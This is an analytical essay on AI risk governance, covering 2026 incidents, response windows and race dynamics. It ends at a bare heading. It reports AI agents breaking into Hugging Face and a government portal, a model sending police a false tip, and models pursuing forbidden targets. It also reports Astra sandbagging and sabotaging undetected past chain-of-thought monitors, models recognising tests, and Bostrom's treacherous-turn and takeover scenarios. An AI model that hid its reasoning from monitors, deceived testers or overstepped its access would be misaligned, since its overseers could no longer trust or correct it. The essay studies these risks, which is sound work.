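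It is less clear whether the intermediate stage served its purpose. OpenAI used it to improve its safeguards. In tests of attempts to trick the models into giving forbidden hacking help, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and Astra 91.5%. But the 2025 framework had not specified what the Critical safeguards would be, and OpenAI was still rewriting it in August, as Astra neared the threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not meet its new controls and continued some of the rest. It judged the safeguards sufficient 25 days after its first announcement. The intermediate stage left enough time for measurement, but OpenAI did much of its preparation at the end of that stage.

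Companies have since begun to move checks earlier. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. By November, the company required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and another before release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a law requiring companies to assess risks whenever they start to train a frontier model or use it internally. As Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains, regulators could then block models that passed a capability threshold without matching gains in safety.

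In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, OpenAI proposes basing industry-wide thresholds partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Developers can compute perplexity throughout training, so a system would be unlikely to cross such a threshold unnoticed between two tests. But perplexity improves gradually, and nobody knows in advance at what value a model becomes able to break into a hospital's network or deceive the people checking it. OpenAI would therefore still need the other tests it proposes.

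### The treacherous turn

More frequent tests help only if the system's behaviour in a test resembles its behaviour elsewhere. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described how this could fail. An AI system with aims its developers would reject might cooperate while it is weak, because it expects them to correct it or shut it down otherwise. It would stop cooperating once it was strong enough that they could no longer stop it. Bostrom called this the *treacherous turn*. Until it happened, people would see the system's behaviour keep improving.

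The takeover story in Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* follows this pattern. A fictional company gives its new model, Sable, an unusually large amount of computing time for hard mathematical problems. Sable develops goals that nobody chose and works out that its developers would change it if they knew. It shows them nothing alarming, copies itself outside the company, and gathers money, helpers and skills before it openly acts against people. Yudkowsky and Soares are confident in the outcome but offer the details only as an illustration.

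The argument holds only if a system has aims of its own, foresees that people will try to correct it, and can hide its ability. Each of these conditions is open to dispute.

To have aims of its own in the relevant sense, a system must pursue something its developers did not intend and keep pursuing it from one task to the next. Yudkowsky and Soares think training normally produces such aims, because it strengthens whatever happens to succeed and gives developers little control over which goals the system ends up with. Most of the misbehaviour that companies have measured is more limited. After the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test, OpenAI set up simulated tests with very hard tasks and forbidden targets as bait. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went for the forbidden targets in 56% of these tests. A model that breaks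 rules to finish its assignment is dangerous, but it may have no further goal once the assignment is over, in which case it would have little reason to wait for a better opportunity.

A model can easily learn what it needs to know to foresee being corrected. Models are trained on huge amounts of text, some of which describes how companies train, test and modify them. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. A model that can do this has some of the knowledge that Bostrom's scenario needs. But it would also need a motive to use that knowledge against its developers, which brings us back to the first premise. A system could know everything about its own training and still have no reason to interfere with it. A lasting goal would give it a reason, because it is more likely to reach the goal if it isn't changed to pursue a different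 one.

Evidence on hiding comes mainly from the *chain of thought*, the text a model writes as it works through a problem before answering. Monitors, usually other AI models, read this text for signs of bad intent. OpenAI calls a model more *monitorable* if its reasoning and actions reliably reveal mistakes or unsafe behaviour. A model that writes down that it is about to cheat is easier to monitor than one that cheats without writing it down. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed at Astra's launch that the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could underperform in tests without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed.

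These results mostly concern what Astra can do when instructed to hide. In OpenAI's other tests, it broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor, and the company found no sign that it disguised longer reasoning as ordinary text. OpenAI therefore thinks evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. But it has also found models harder to monitor as they become more capable. The company wants monitorability to be the main condition for passing its first proposed threshold. That idea builds on a 22 November essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who asked developers to agree on how much monitoring must improve before each threshold, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

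If models can recognise tests, a good result is weaker evidence of how they would behave in real situations. Imagine two systems that would each misbehave half the time when they believed a situation was real. One never recognises a test, so it has a 0.1% chance of behaving well in ten tests in a row. The other recognises 95% of tests and behaves well in all of those, so its chance is 78%. Ten clean results would almost rule out the first kind of system but would be only weak evidence against the second. Astra never took the bait in OpenAI's simulated tests. Better training would explain that result, and OpenAI has other evidence for better training, but recognition of the tests would explain it too.

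### Why a warning might come anyway

Many people who accept all three premises still doubt that the turn would come without warning. A system would get better at hiding gradually, so there should be a stage when it has unwanted aims but hides them badly. Large companies also run their models on millions of tasks. If a system revealed its aims only once in 100,000 tasks, the chance that it would do so at least once in a million independent tasks would be above 99.99%. It would have to hide its aims almost perfectly from the start to avoid ever revealing them.

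However, somebody has to notice the trace and understand it. Bostrom anticipated that if each generation of systems caused fewer visible accidents than the last, people might understandably but wrongly conclude that smarter systems are safer, and give them more freedom. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks from its staff's work and found that Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. That is good news if the remaining flags capture most of what goes wrong, but much less reassuring if monitors are missing a growing share. The number of flags alone is not enough to tell which is the case.

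Independent testing is another reason to expect a warning. Suppose five organisations examine a system and each has a 30% chance of missing a hidden aim. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five miss it is about 0.2%. But if they all rely on tests that the system recognises, they may all miss it for the same reason, and the chance could be close to 30% again. Using different methods therefore matters more than adding testers.

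OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators in November. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, while METR will look at alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research has the task closest to Bostrom's scenario. It will assess whether training rewarded subversion, whether strong tests can bring it out, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. Six people will work on this inside OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but points out that Altman had promised them employee-level access and that these agreements provide less.

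The events of 2026 also count against the idea that no warning will come. The Hugging Face incident was a survivable failure in which AI agents acted outside their authority. California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, describes it as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Those would be bounded losses in the sense used here, and OpenAI has yet to answer the claim of 80 incidents in court. Still, it is hard to argue that the public has had no warning. OpenAI responded by cutting frontier training off from the live internet and monitoring all internal use of models with tools.

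These warnings were about agents that overreached in ways people could detect. They gave good reason to expect more such overreach, and they prompted measures that would also hinder a system with hidden aims. They provide less evidence about whether such a system exists or would slip up first. A developer that trains a model until the visible overreach stops may have removed the cause, or only the behaviour that its tests can detect. It is still an open question whether people would get a warning about hidden aims, and the decline in monitorability makes that question more pressing.

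### When systems stop needing people

People can pass every test and heed every warning and still lose an advantage they were counting on. For example, engineers have leverage while AI companies need them, but that leverage may end before anyone uses it. In the Sable story, the AI needs people for a while to keep power stations and factories running, but they never use that time to bargain because they don't know they are in a conflict.

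In AI research, OpenAI's thresholds for self-improvement mark the start and end of the stage in which AI assists researchers but still depends on them. At High, AI is a strong assistant to each researcher, and at Critical it no longer needs the researchers. METR's interviews at Anthropic this autumn found staff using models mainly as assistants, so this stage is under way there and has not been skipped. Amdahl's law suggests that it could end abruptly, when AI takes over the last tasks that researchers still do.

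Amodei has proposed a law to lengthen this stage. For 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable model, a company could use it for safety work but not to develop the next frontier models. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic is trying out its own 14-day wait. If each model built its successor as soon as the wait ended, a 60- to 90-day rule would allow at most four to six generations a year, and a 14-day rule 26. Today's models take months to develop anyway, so the shorter wait would become a serious limit only if AI research had already accelerated enormously. Either wait would only give people time to notice that they are about to become unnecessary, and they would still have to decide what to do about it.

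### Telling a skipped step from a missed one

Suppose a company discovers that its newest model has a dangerous ability nobody expected. The intermediate stage may never have occurred, or it may have occurred without anyone noticing. The company can investigate by testing the checkpoints it saved during training. If the ability rose gradually across the checkpoints, the stage occurred and the earlier tests missed it. If one checkpoint shows no sign of the ability and the next, saved shortly afterwards, shows all of it, the stage was skipped. Since some models can underperform on purpose, this last conclusion requires evidence that the earlier checkpoint wasn't doing so.

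After a serious failure, investigators could check whether a warning had been skipped by searching the records of earlier systems for smaller attempts at the same thing. Any they found would be warnings that people had overlooked, while finding none would suggest a skipped warning, provided the records were complete and the monitors could have recognised an attempt. For dependence on people, the evidence would be whether a walkout would ever have stopped the project, and whether the people who could have walked out had any way of knowing it.

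The two cases also need different remedies. More frequent tests and better records would catch a step that people had missed. If the step never occurs, testing cannot find it, and safeguards have to be in place before there is evidence that they are needed, which makes it much harder to persuade a company or a legislature to pay for them. Outsiders are beginning to get some of the material they would need to distinguish the two cases, because Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI includes records of flagged behaviour and selected training checkpoints.

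## Response time: how long people take to act together

In symbols, a collective response comes in time only if

D + A + I < W

where D, A and I are the times people need for detection, agreement and implementation, and W is the response window. The sum assumes that each stage waits for the one before, which preparation can change. For example, a company that can cut its agents off from the internet with one command needs almost no time to carry out that decision.

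Nobody knows how long the window W is, because nobody knows how capable AI has to become before acting stops working. A made-up end point can still show how the window depends on the pace of progress. Suppose people get their first usable evidence when the 50% time horizon is 16 hours, and acting stops working when it reaches 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. The 167-hour figure is not a danger threshold established by research. The horizon would have to grow 10.4-fold, which takes about 3.4 doublings (log₂ 10.4).

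| Doubling time | Response window |
|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months |
| Four months | 13.5 months |
| Seven months | 24 months |

Halving the doubling time halves the time people have to respond. A mistake about the danger level matters less. If the true level were twice as high, at 334 hours, people would gain only one more doubling, or three to seven months.

### Fast and slow responses in the past

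The ozone layer is a standard example of successful international action. In May 1985, three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey published their discovery of the ozone hole. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limits the chemicals responsible, 28 months later, in September 1987. It entered into force in January 1989, 43 months after the paper. Diplomats had a head start, because chemists had warned about these chemicals in 1974 and governments had signed a framework convention two months before the 1985 paper, but 28 months is still longer than any of the windows in the table. In that time, a horizon that doubled every four months would grow 128-fold, from 16 hours to about a working year.

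The European Union's AI Act took longer. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and lawmakers added the rules on general-purpose models during the negotiations. The act entered into force in August 2024, but the Commission could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models until August 2026, 63 months after the proposal. Its drafters were not trying to beat a deadline, so this timeline shows the pace of ordinary lawmaking, not how fast the EU could act in an emergency.

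Emergency measures can be far quicker. Health officials in Wuhan reported a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases on 31 December 2019, and the Chinese government locked the city down 23 days later. Britain's first national lockdown came 83 days after the same report. Both responses would fit within a window of ten months, but the virus was spreading so fast that governments had much less time to act. In each case one government could give the order, whereas the Montreal Protocol and the AI Act needed many governments to agree on a text.

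### From the Hugging Face break-in to the pauses

The events of 2026 are a closer test because frontier AI models posed the danger, and the companies that built them had to respond first. *Inteligența artificială a acționat singură timp de patru zile* (Moise, 2026) reports that between 9 and 13 July, two OpenAI models took about 17,600 actions from first getting internet access to breaking into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. One of the two was an experimental model that OpenAI had never planned to release. *OpenAI and Hugging Face team up to fix security flaw* (Geo News, 2026) gives the dates when the two companies disclosed the break-in.

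| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the break-in ended |
|---|---|---|
| 9–13 July | OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face | 0 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face makes the break-in public | 3 |
| 21 July | OpenAI says its models were responsible | 8 |
| By 4 August | OpenAI pauses training of Astra | 22 at most |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces this pause | 36 |
| 20 September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | 69 |
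| 26 September | OpenAI announces the second pause | 75 |
| 28 September | OpenAI shelves the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | 77 |
| 1 October | OpenAI resumes training | 80 |
| 23 October | OpenAI announces that it has resumed | 102 |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces a delay to its next model | 140 |

OpenAI's researchers took about a week to discover the break-in, according to 杨 in *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*. The company already had monitoring tools that could detect what its models were trying to do, but it had not used them on this test because it had underestimated the system. OpenAI could therefore have shortened D with the tools it already had.

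Once OpenAI knew about the break-in, it immediately froze some research projects, then reopened them one by one under tighter controls. When it announced the Astra pause on 18 August, the pause had already lasted more than two weeks, so it must have begun within about three weeks of the break-in. Altman said no single event had led to the pause. Several research findings had shown varying degrees of misalignment, and capabilities were rising faster than the researchers had expected. The 22 days in the table are therefore only a rough measure of how long OpenAI took to respond to the break-in itself.

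The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* reports that OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for the company and the world. A warning shot is a harmful or alarming event that people can survive and that reveals a larger danger of the same kind. Such an event leaves one window for stopping it and another for preventing something worse. OpenAI missed the first, which lasted about four days in the case of this break-in. The second was still open, and OpenAI used part of it to improve its controls.

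The September pause followed another lapse, in which a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* puts the length of the pause at 11 days. Boston 25 News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety since the attack on Hugging Face* dates the announcement of the pause to 26 September, the day after OpenAI's disclosure. That would have left anyone outside OpenAI five days to influence the terms of the restart. The public did not learn that training had resumed until three weeks after it restarted.

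OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best example of a timely response. The company's own researchers raised concerns about unauthorised behaviour, and it held the model back before any customer could use it, according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety Since the Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). This response came in time to address dangers that begin with release, but it does less about those that begin while a company trains a model or uses it internally, as the Hugging Face break-in did.

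Several other incidents took much longer to reach the public. An OpenAI agent entered an Australian government portal for health statistics on 18 June. Australia's prime minister revealed it on 24 September, 98 days later, and complained that OpenAI had taken too long. Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, and Google confirmed this on 18 September after an inquiry from *The Wall Street Journal*. Anthropic took 83 days to disclose that one of its models had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. These incidents were small, but they show how late a government's D may start. With a four-month doubling time, the horizon grows by about 75% in 98 days.

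Anthropic's delay differs in that no incident prompted it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says he still considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, but wants to slow down. His company moved *pretraining* of its next frontier model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic is using the six weeks or more to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and that it has fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Smaller-scale research continues and will make up some of the lost time. The company says it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its security by January.

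Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. Anthropic also released new models on 9 November, so customers noticed no pause. The post also says that Anthropic had already told investors in October, in its prospectus, about a delay of more than a month. Because a false statement in a prospectus would carry legal risk, the post's author believes the company did move something. At a four-month doubling time, six weeks is about a third of a doubling, which is useful to a company securing its own computers but gives a legislature little time to act.

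Single companies needed days or weeks to act. They could use powers they already had and decide when to stop using them. Wider responses would have to include rivals, and no agreement had bound them all by the time OpenAI resumed training.

### A court order to stop a model

A government could stop a company that did not want to stop itself. The US Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI when the break-in happened, and Amodei was still urging it to on 30 November. CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI* reports that in September senators discussed a power to block unsafe models. Congress then left for its pre-election break without advancing the proposal.

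One draft law would create such a power but make it hard to use. Politico published the text on 16 October, and critics attributed it to Anthropic, which confirmed the same day that it was circulating the draft among lawmakers. The government could block a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

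Under Anthropic's draft AI bill, an outside evaluator who finds an imminent risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department would then have to make its own case to a federal court in Washington, where a judge would decide whether to suspend the model. No other department, agency or officer could suspend a model's development, release or internal use, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block*.

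The 72 hours are a small part of the delay. Because the risk must be imminent, the department could have good evidence for months and still be unable to win its case. Suppose the first evidence of a danger appears ten months before it is too late to prevent the harm, and a judge accepts that the risk is imminent once one month is left. The court then can't act for the first nine months. A power that took effect when a model reached a set level of ability would start earlier, but it would also stop some harmless models.

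*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which two House members introduced in July. Under the draft, the court would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. It would have to weigh the harm of blocking the model, but the draft does not mention the harm of leaving it in use. The evaluators could certify themselves, and critics expect them to compete by offering the least demanding audits. The draft would also override some state laws and prevent states from suspending a model over catastrophic risks. Hashim does credit it with useful provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

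Anthropic defended the draft on the day it became public. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports that a spokesperson told the news agency AFP the draft would give the government the ability to "block or deter dangerous deployments". After critics objected, the company's head of federal affairs said the wording on state laws was not precise enough and would change. Anthropic had already written to California's governor on 15 October, the day before Politico published the draft. In that letter, the company supported court orders against models that pose a serious risk, but opposed requiring developers to build switches that shut down whole models. It said that disabling one agent or cutting off one customer would work better. That may be true when a single agent misbehaves, but these narrower measures would not help much if every copy of the model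 had the same fault.

As of 5 November, Anthropic's bill was still an early private draft, one of several proposals before Congress, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Amodei's proposals of 30 November went further. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), they would let regulators block a model based on capability thresholds, without waiting for a disaster to be imminent, and would leave states free to set stricter rules.

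In June the Trump administration, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to two of its models at once. Anthropic halted access to them on 12 June, the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and access returned the next day. An official who can stop a model within a day can do so for bad reasons as well as good ones. Involving a judge guards against that but slows the response.

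### A century of progress in a decade

Most of these delays occur because people need time to investigate, argue and hold hearings, and faster technology does not by itself shorten them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates the problem by imagining the events of 1925 to 2025 packed into ten years. In that decade, the first atomic bomb test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, and the Second World War lasts around seven months. The Cuban Missile Crisis takes 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the actual negotiations, later wrote that if they had needed to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have taken a much riskier course.

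MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade, because the research effort it supplies could grow much faster than human research effort, which grows by less than 5% a year. When they wrote in 2025, the efficiency of running AI models was rising about tenfold a year and the computing power available to run them about 2.5-fold. If both trends continued, the research effort that AI could supply would grow 25-fold a year.

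This makes little difference while AI does a tiny share of research, but a large difference once AI does as much as people. Say that people and AI each supply one unit of effort. A year later, AI supplies 25 units and people about 1.04, so the total has grown from 2 to about 26, or thirteenfold. When AI's share was tiny, total effort grew by a few per cent a year.

Thirteen times as much effort may not produce thirteen times as many discoveries. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect less acceleration in fields where experiments are slow or expensive, such as drug development, than in mathematics or computer science. They also expect limits on power, chips and data to eventually slow the growth of AI training. The tenfold speedup in their story is an assumption. METR's estimate for Anthropic this autumn, a doubling of speed on well-specified tasks, would shorten the 13-day missile crisis to six and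 a half days, which still leaves time to consider a decision overnight.

They conclude that it can make sense to leave some of the problems that advanced AI causes until it arrives, because it might help solve many of them. But some problems will come before AI can help, and some solutions will no longer be available later. For example, an agreement to share power after AGI is easier to reach while nobody knows who will hold it.

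### A model of the race between AI and its overseers

EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, has built a mathematical model of how the response window could close without any single dramatic event. It concerns the AI labour that goes into building the next generation of AI, and divides that labour into two pools. *Cooperative* labour tends to produce successors that people can oversee and correct. *Uncooperative* labour tends to produce successors that are harder to oversee. If q is the uncooperative share, then

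q′ = γ(F_u/F − q)

Here F_u/F is the uncooperative share of newly produced labour, and γ sets how fast new systems replace old ones. The rate q′ measures change against the growth of AI labour instead of calendar time, so the same path takes less calendar time if AI develops faster.

F_u depends on several processes. Cooperative systems and human developers accidentally produce some uncooperative labour, a process EleutherAI calls leakage, and uncooperative labour also reproduces itself. Developers build monitors and fix the problems they find, but new kinds of failure and deliberate evasion make other problems harder to detect. If m is the stock of misbehaviour that monitors cover and e is the stock they miss, monitors cover a share m/(m + e) of all misbehaviour. Developers have fixed only some of the problems covered, and only those fixes limit the uncooperative pool.

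A simplified version shows why fixing matters so much. Leave out human labour, let both pools reproduce equally well, and assume that developers turn a constant share f of uncooperative work into cooperative work. If a share k of cooperative work leaks, q eventually settles at

q = (1 − f)k / (1 − (1 − f)(1 − k))

If leakage is 10%, a made-up figure, the uncooperative share of labour settles at 9% when developers fix half of it and at 19% when they fix 30%. If they fix none, the share rises to 100%, however small the leakage, because labour enters the uncooperative pool and never leaves.

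In EleutherAI's full model, the share that developers fix changes as monitoring and evasion compete. In its central estimate, the uncooperative share of AI labour rises from 5% to about 25%. EleutherAI treats anything above 10% as high risk, a threshold it admits is somewhat arbitrary. Halving the estimated leakage would bring the result just under 10%, as would making detection and repair three to six times more effective. Under somewhat more pessimistic assumptions, the uncooperative pool takes over completely.

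If AI labour keeps growing at the rate EleutherAI assumes, it will match human labour in AI development after about a year. Among the simulated futures in which q eventually passes 20%, the typical one passes it 1.4 years after that. The fastest quarter take less than five months after the match, and the slowest quarter take more than three years. Counting from the model's starting point, the fastest quarter of failures reach 20% within about 17 months, and the typical failure takes about 28 months, the same as the time between the ozone hole paper and the signing of the Montreal Protocol.

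These dates deserve little weight, as EleutherAI cautions. The model treats all the misbehaviour that companies now observe as if it reproduced itself, which is not true today. Key numbers, including leakage and the advantage of evasion over monitoring, rest on weak evidence, and the curves are smooth partly because the model assumes those rates are constant. Most importantly, the model keeps policy fixed, so nobody in it reacts to rising misbehaviour by moving staff to safety or stopping a training run, both of which OpenAI did in 2026. The model is therefore evidence about how long the window may be, but not about how fast people respond.

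In most simulated failures, visible misbehaviour rises along with the real amount, but less than it should, because uncooperative systems weaken the monitoring. Every good future also has a bad one that looks almost the same, so people who waited until the data let them distinguish the two would lose some of the time they had to respond. EleutherAI recommends keeping old models and old tests, so that newer tests can reveal how much the earlier ones missed.

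### Exercises with human players

Mathematical models of this kind leave out decisions, so some researchers have watched people make them in role-playing exercises. In one of these, Intelligence Rising, teams act as governments and AI companies while the technology advances. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years. Races between the teams were destabilising, and cooperation between states was important for avoiding catastrophe. Players reached international agreements, but these were often fragile, and an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game.

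The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, has run a crisis exercise called Robot Insurgency, in which players act as senior US security officials during cyberattacks whose source is unclear. The appropriate response depends on whether a foreign state, a criminal group or an AI system acting on its own is responsible. The Hugging Face case had a mild version of this problem. Hugging Face publicly reported that an AI agent had attacked it, and five days later OpenAI publicly stated that the agent was its own.

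Exercises like these show where decisions can get stuck, which helps identify what to prepare. But they are poor evidence about how long real decisions take, because the designers choose how fast AI advances and what each team can do, and the players know that delay will cause no real harm.

### Whether people could respond faster

Events in 2026 give some support to the view that crises speed institutions up. OpenAI paused Astra a couple of weeks after discovering the break-in, and the June order on Anthropic's models took effect at once. Both decisions used existing authority, OpenAI's over its own computers and the US government's over exports. Lawmakers, who had to create new authority, proposed bills in July but did not enact one that autumn. A crisis also has to be visible to speed institutions up. If the danger builds up without a public accident, as it can in EleutherAI's model, the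 emergency may begin when most of the time to respond is gone.

AI has already helped people carry out decisions, and it may also help them decide. During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from their own restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before it resumed training 11 days later. But this help has limits. In October, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses from an earlier pilot review, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

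How much time AI saves depends on which stage it shortens. Suppose a response takes 24 months: four for detection, 14 for agreement and six for implementation. If AI made detection and implementation ten times faster, the total would fall only to 15 months, too late for the 13.5-month window in the earlier example. If AI advice also halved the time needed for agreement, the response would take eight months and arrive in time. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want people to build and test AI tools for advice and deal-making before they need them. The parties must still trust the advice, which may be difficult if a rival built the system or the danger is that AI systems deceive people.

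Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, raise a deeper objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between advances in AI methods, the products built on those methods, and the adoption of those products by people and organisations. They argue that technology changes society mainly through adoption, which takes decades. Factories needed around 40 years to benefit fully from electricity, because owners had to redesign buildings and working practices around it. Organisations adopt AI even more slowly where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the windows in the example above measure the wrong thing, and society has years to adjust even after a sudden rise in AI's ability.

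The objection is strongest for dangers that need widespread adoption. A hospital cannot become dependent on an AI system before using it, and workers do not become replaceable as soon as a model passes a test. For these dangers, counting only the months of capability progress probably underestimates how long people have to respond.

The argument that slow adoption gives people time to respond is weaker for dangers that begin inside AI companies. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face was an internal research model with no customers. AI companies also adopt their own models faster than hospitals or factories do, and AI can speed up AI research without anyone outside the companies having to redesign anything. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the break-in was a security failure with limited damage, and that capability alone does not give a system power over the world. Some critics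 of the industry likewise blame the 2026 incidents on lax security. If so, ordinary precautions such as better isolation and monitoring may prevent the next one. But companies have to take those precautions before they train or test the next model, and slow adoption elsewhere does not give them more time to do so.

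## Why rivals who want to slow down may still race

OpenAI's pauses applied only to OpenAI. A response that covers several companies or countries requires rivals to hold back together, and they may fail to even if they would all prefer a slower pace. Whether they succeed depends largely on what each expects to gain by racing while the others hold back.

### Two games with the same best outcome

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, represents such situations with payoffs, which are numbers that measure how much each participant likes an outcome. Suppose two developers each decide whether to slow down or race. In this invented example, each gets 4 if both slow down and 2 if both race. A developer that slows down alone gets 0, because its rival gets ahead.

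If racing alone gives 3, the game is a *stag hunt*, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only together, while any of them can run off and catch a hare alone. If the other developer slows down with probability p, slowing gives 4p on average and racing gives 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Slowing is therefore better if p is above two-thirds. With the same preferences, two developers will slow down if each is 70% confident that the other will, but race if each is only 60% confident.

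If racing alone gives 5, the game is a *prisoner's dilemma*. Racing then gives 2 + 3p on average, which is more than the 4p from slowing down, whatever p is. Both developers race and get 2, although each would get 4 if both slowed down. Trust doesn't help, because even a developer that is certain its rival will slow down gets more by racing (5 rather than 4).

The payoffs depend on what the developers believe about AI. Racing while rivals slow down is worth more to them if they think a lead would be decisive. If they fear a catastrophe that would harm them all, they see less value in an outcome where everyone races.

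| Belief | Racing alone | Both racing | When slowing is the better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lead is useful | 3 | 2 | The rival is more than 2/3 likely to slow |
| A lead is decisive | 5 | 2 | Never |
| Racing together is very dangerous | 3 | 0.5 | The rival is more than 1/3 likely to slow |
| A lead is decisive, and racing together is catastrophic | 5 | −2 | The rival is less than 2/3 likely to slow |

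The last row is the game of *chicken*, in which two drivers head straight at each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Here a developer should slow down if it expects its rival to race, so each benefits from looking reckless. Fear of catastrophe can therefore make one side slow down without producing an agreement. This fear leads to more cooperation if developers think a lone racer could also cause the catastrophe, because racing alone is then less attractive.

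The two sides may also disagree about how much a lead matters. If one government thinks a lead is decisive, it will race whatever the other does. The other government might have slowed down if it could trust its rival to do the same, but it can't, so it races too.

### Whether a lead would be decisive

Bostrom calls a lead large enough for complete world domination a *decisive strategic advantage*. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that countries overestimate their chance of gaining this advantage and underestimate the dangers of trying. They think supporters of a race see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, so they start from that model and change its payoffs one by one.

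The dangers of a race lower the payoff for each rival if both race. A race makes it more likely that a misaligned system takes over, that someone misuses an obedient one, or that a country starts a war to stop a rival from winning. Solving alignment would remove only the first of these dangers. Racing also leaves less time for safety research. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models, or use its help, before the next replaces it.

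Several things reduce the benefit of racing while a rival slows down. A country might need to be many generations of AI ahead to dominate a rival, and such a lead is hard to keep because rivals can steal a model's weights or train their own models on its answers. A government that expects to lose might also attack the leader's data centres. An intelligence explosion could create a large lead very quickly, but it would also make the leading country more likely to lose control of its own systems.

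After these two changes, racing is still never the worse choice in their numbers. The game becomes a stag hunt only when they raise the payoff for both slowing from 3 to 5, arguing that cooperation would bring further benefits and reduce the risk of war. Slowing is then better if the other side is more than one-third likely to slow. They mean the numbers to show only the order of preference, so the one-third is not an estimate. But in raising that payoff, they assume that cooperation can work, which supporters of a race doubt. The argument is therefore a better reason to try to make cooperation work than to slow down without it.

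Evidence about military advantage is thin. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, written at Los Alamos National Laboratory, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) said they knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority. They added that a country with such a breakthrough would keep it secret and that one would be very hard to forecast. For example, at the rate of progress between 1994 and 2016, researchers would have needed until the 2070s to predict the shapes of the most complex proteins as accurately as the AI system AlphaFold did. The paper dates from November 2025, before the jump in AI hacking ability that the UK AI Security Institute reported. In any case, a government that believes a lead is decisive will race even if it is wrong.

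Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argued in 2025 that countries were not yet racing to AGI, because governments had invested relatively little in frontier models and researchers still moved between countries. They warned that a government could start a race by acting as if one were under way. This concern has become more pressing. According to the defence and strategy outlet War on the Rocks (2026), President Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's latest five-year plan calls for the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology.

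### A race in which teams cut corners

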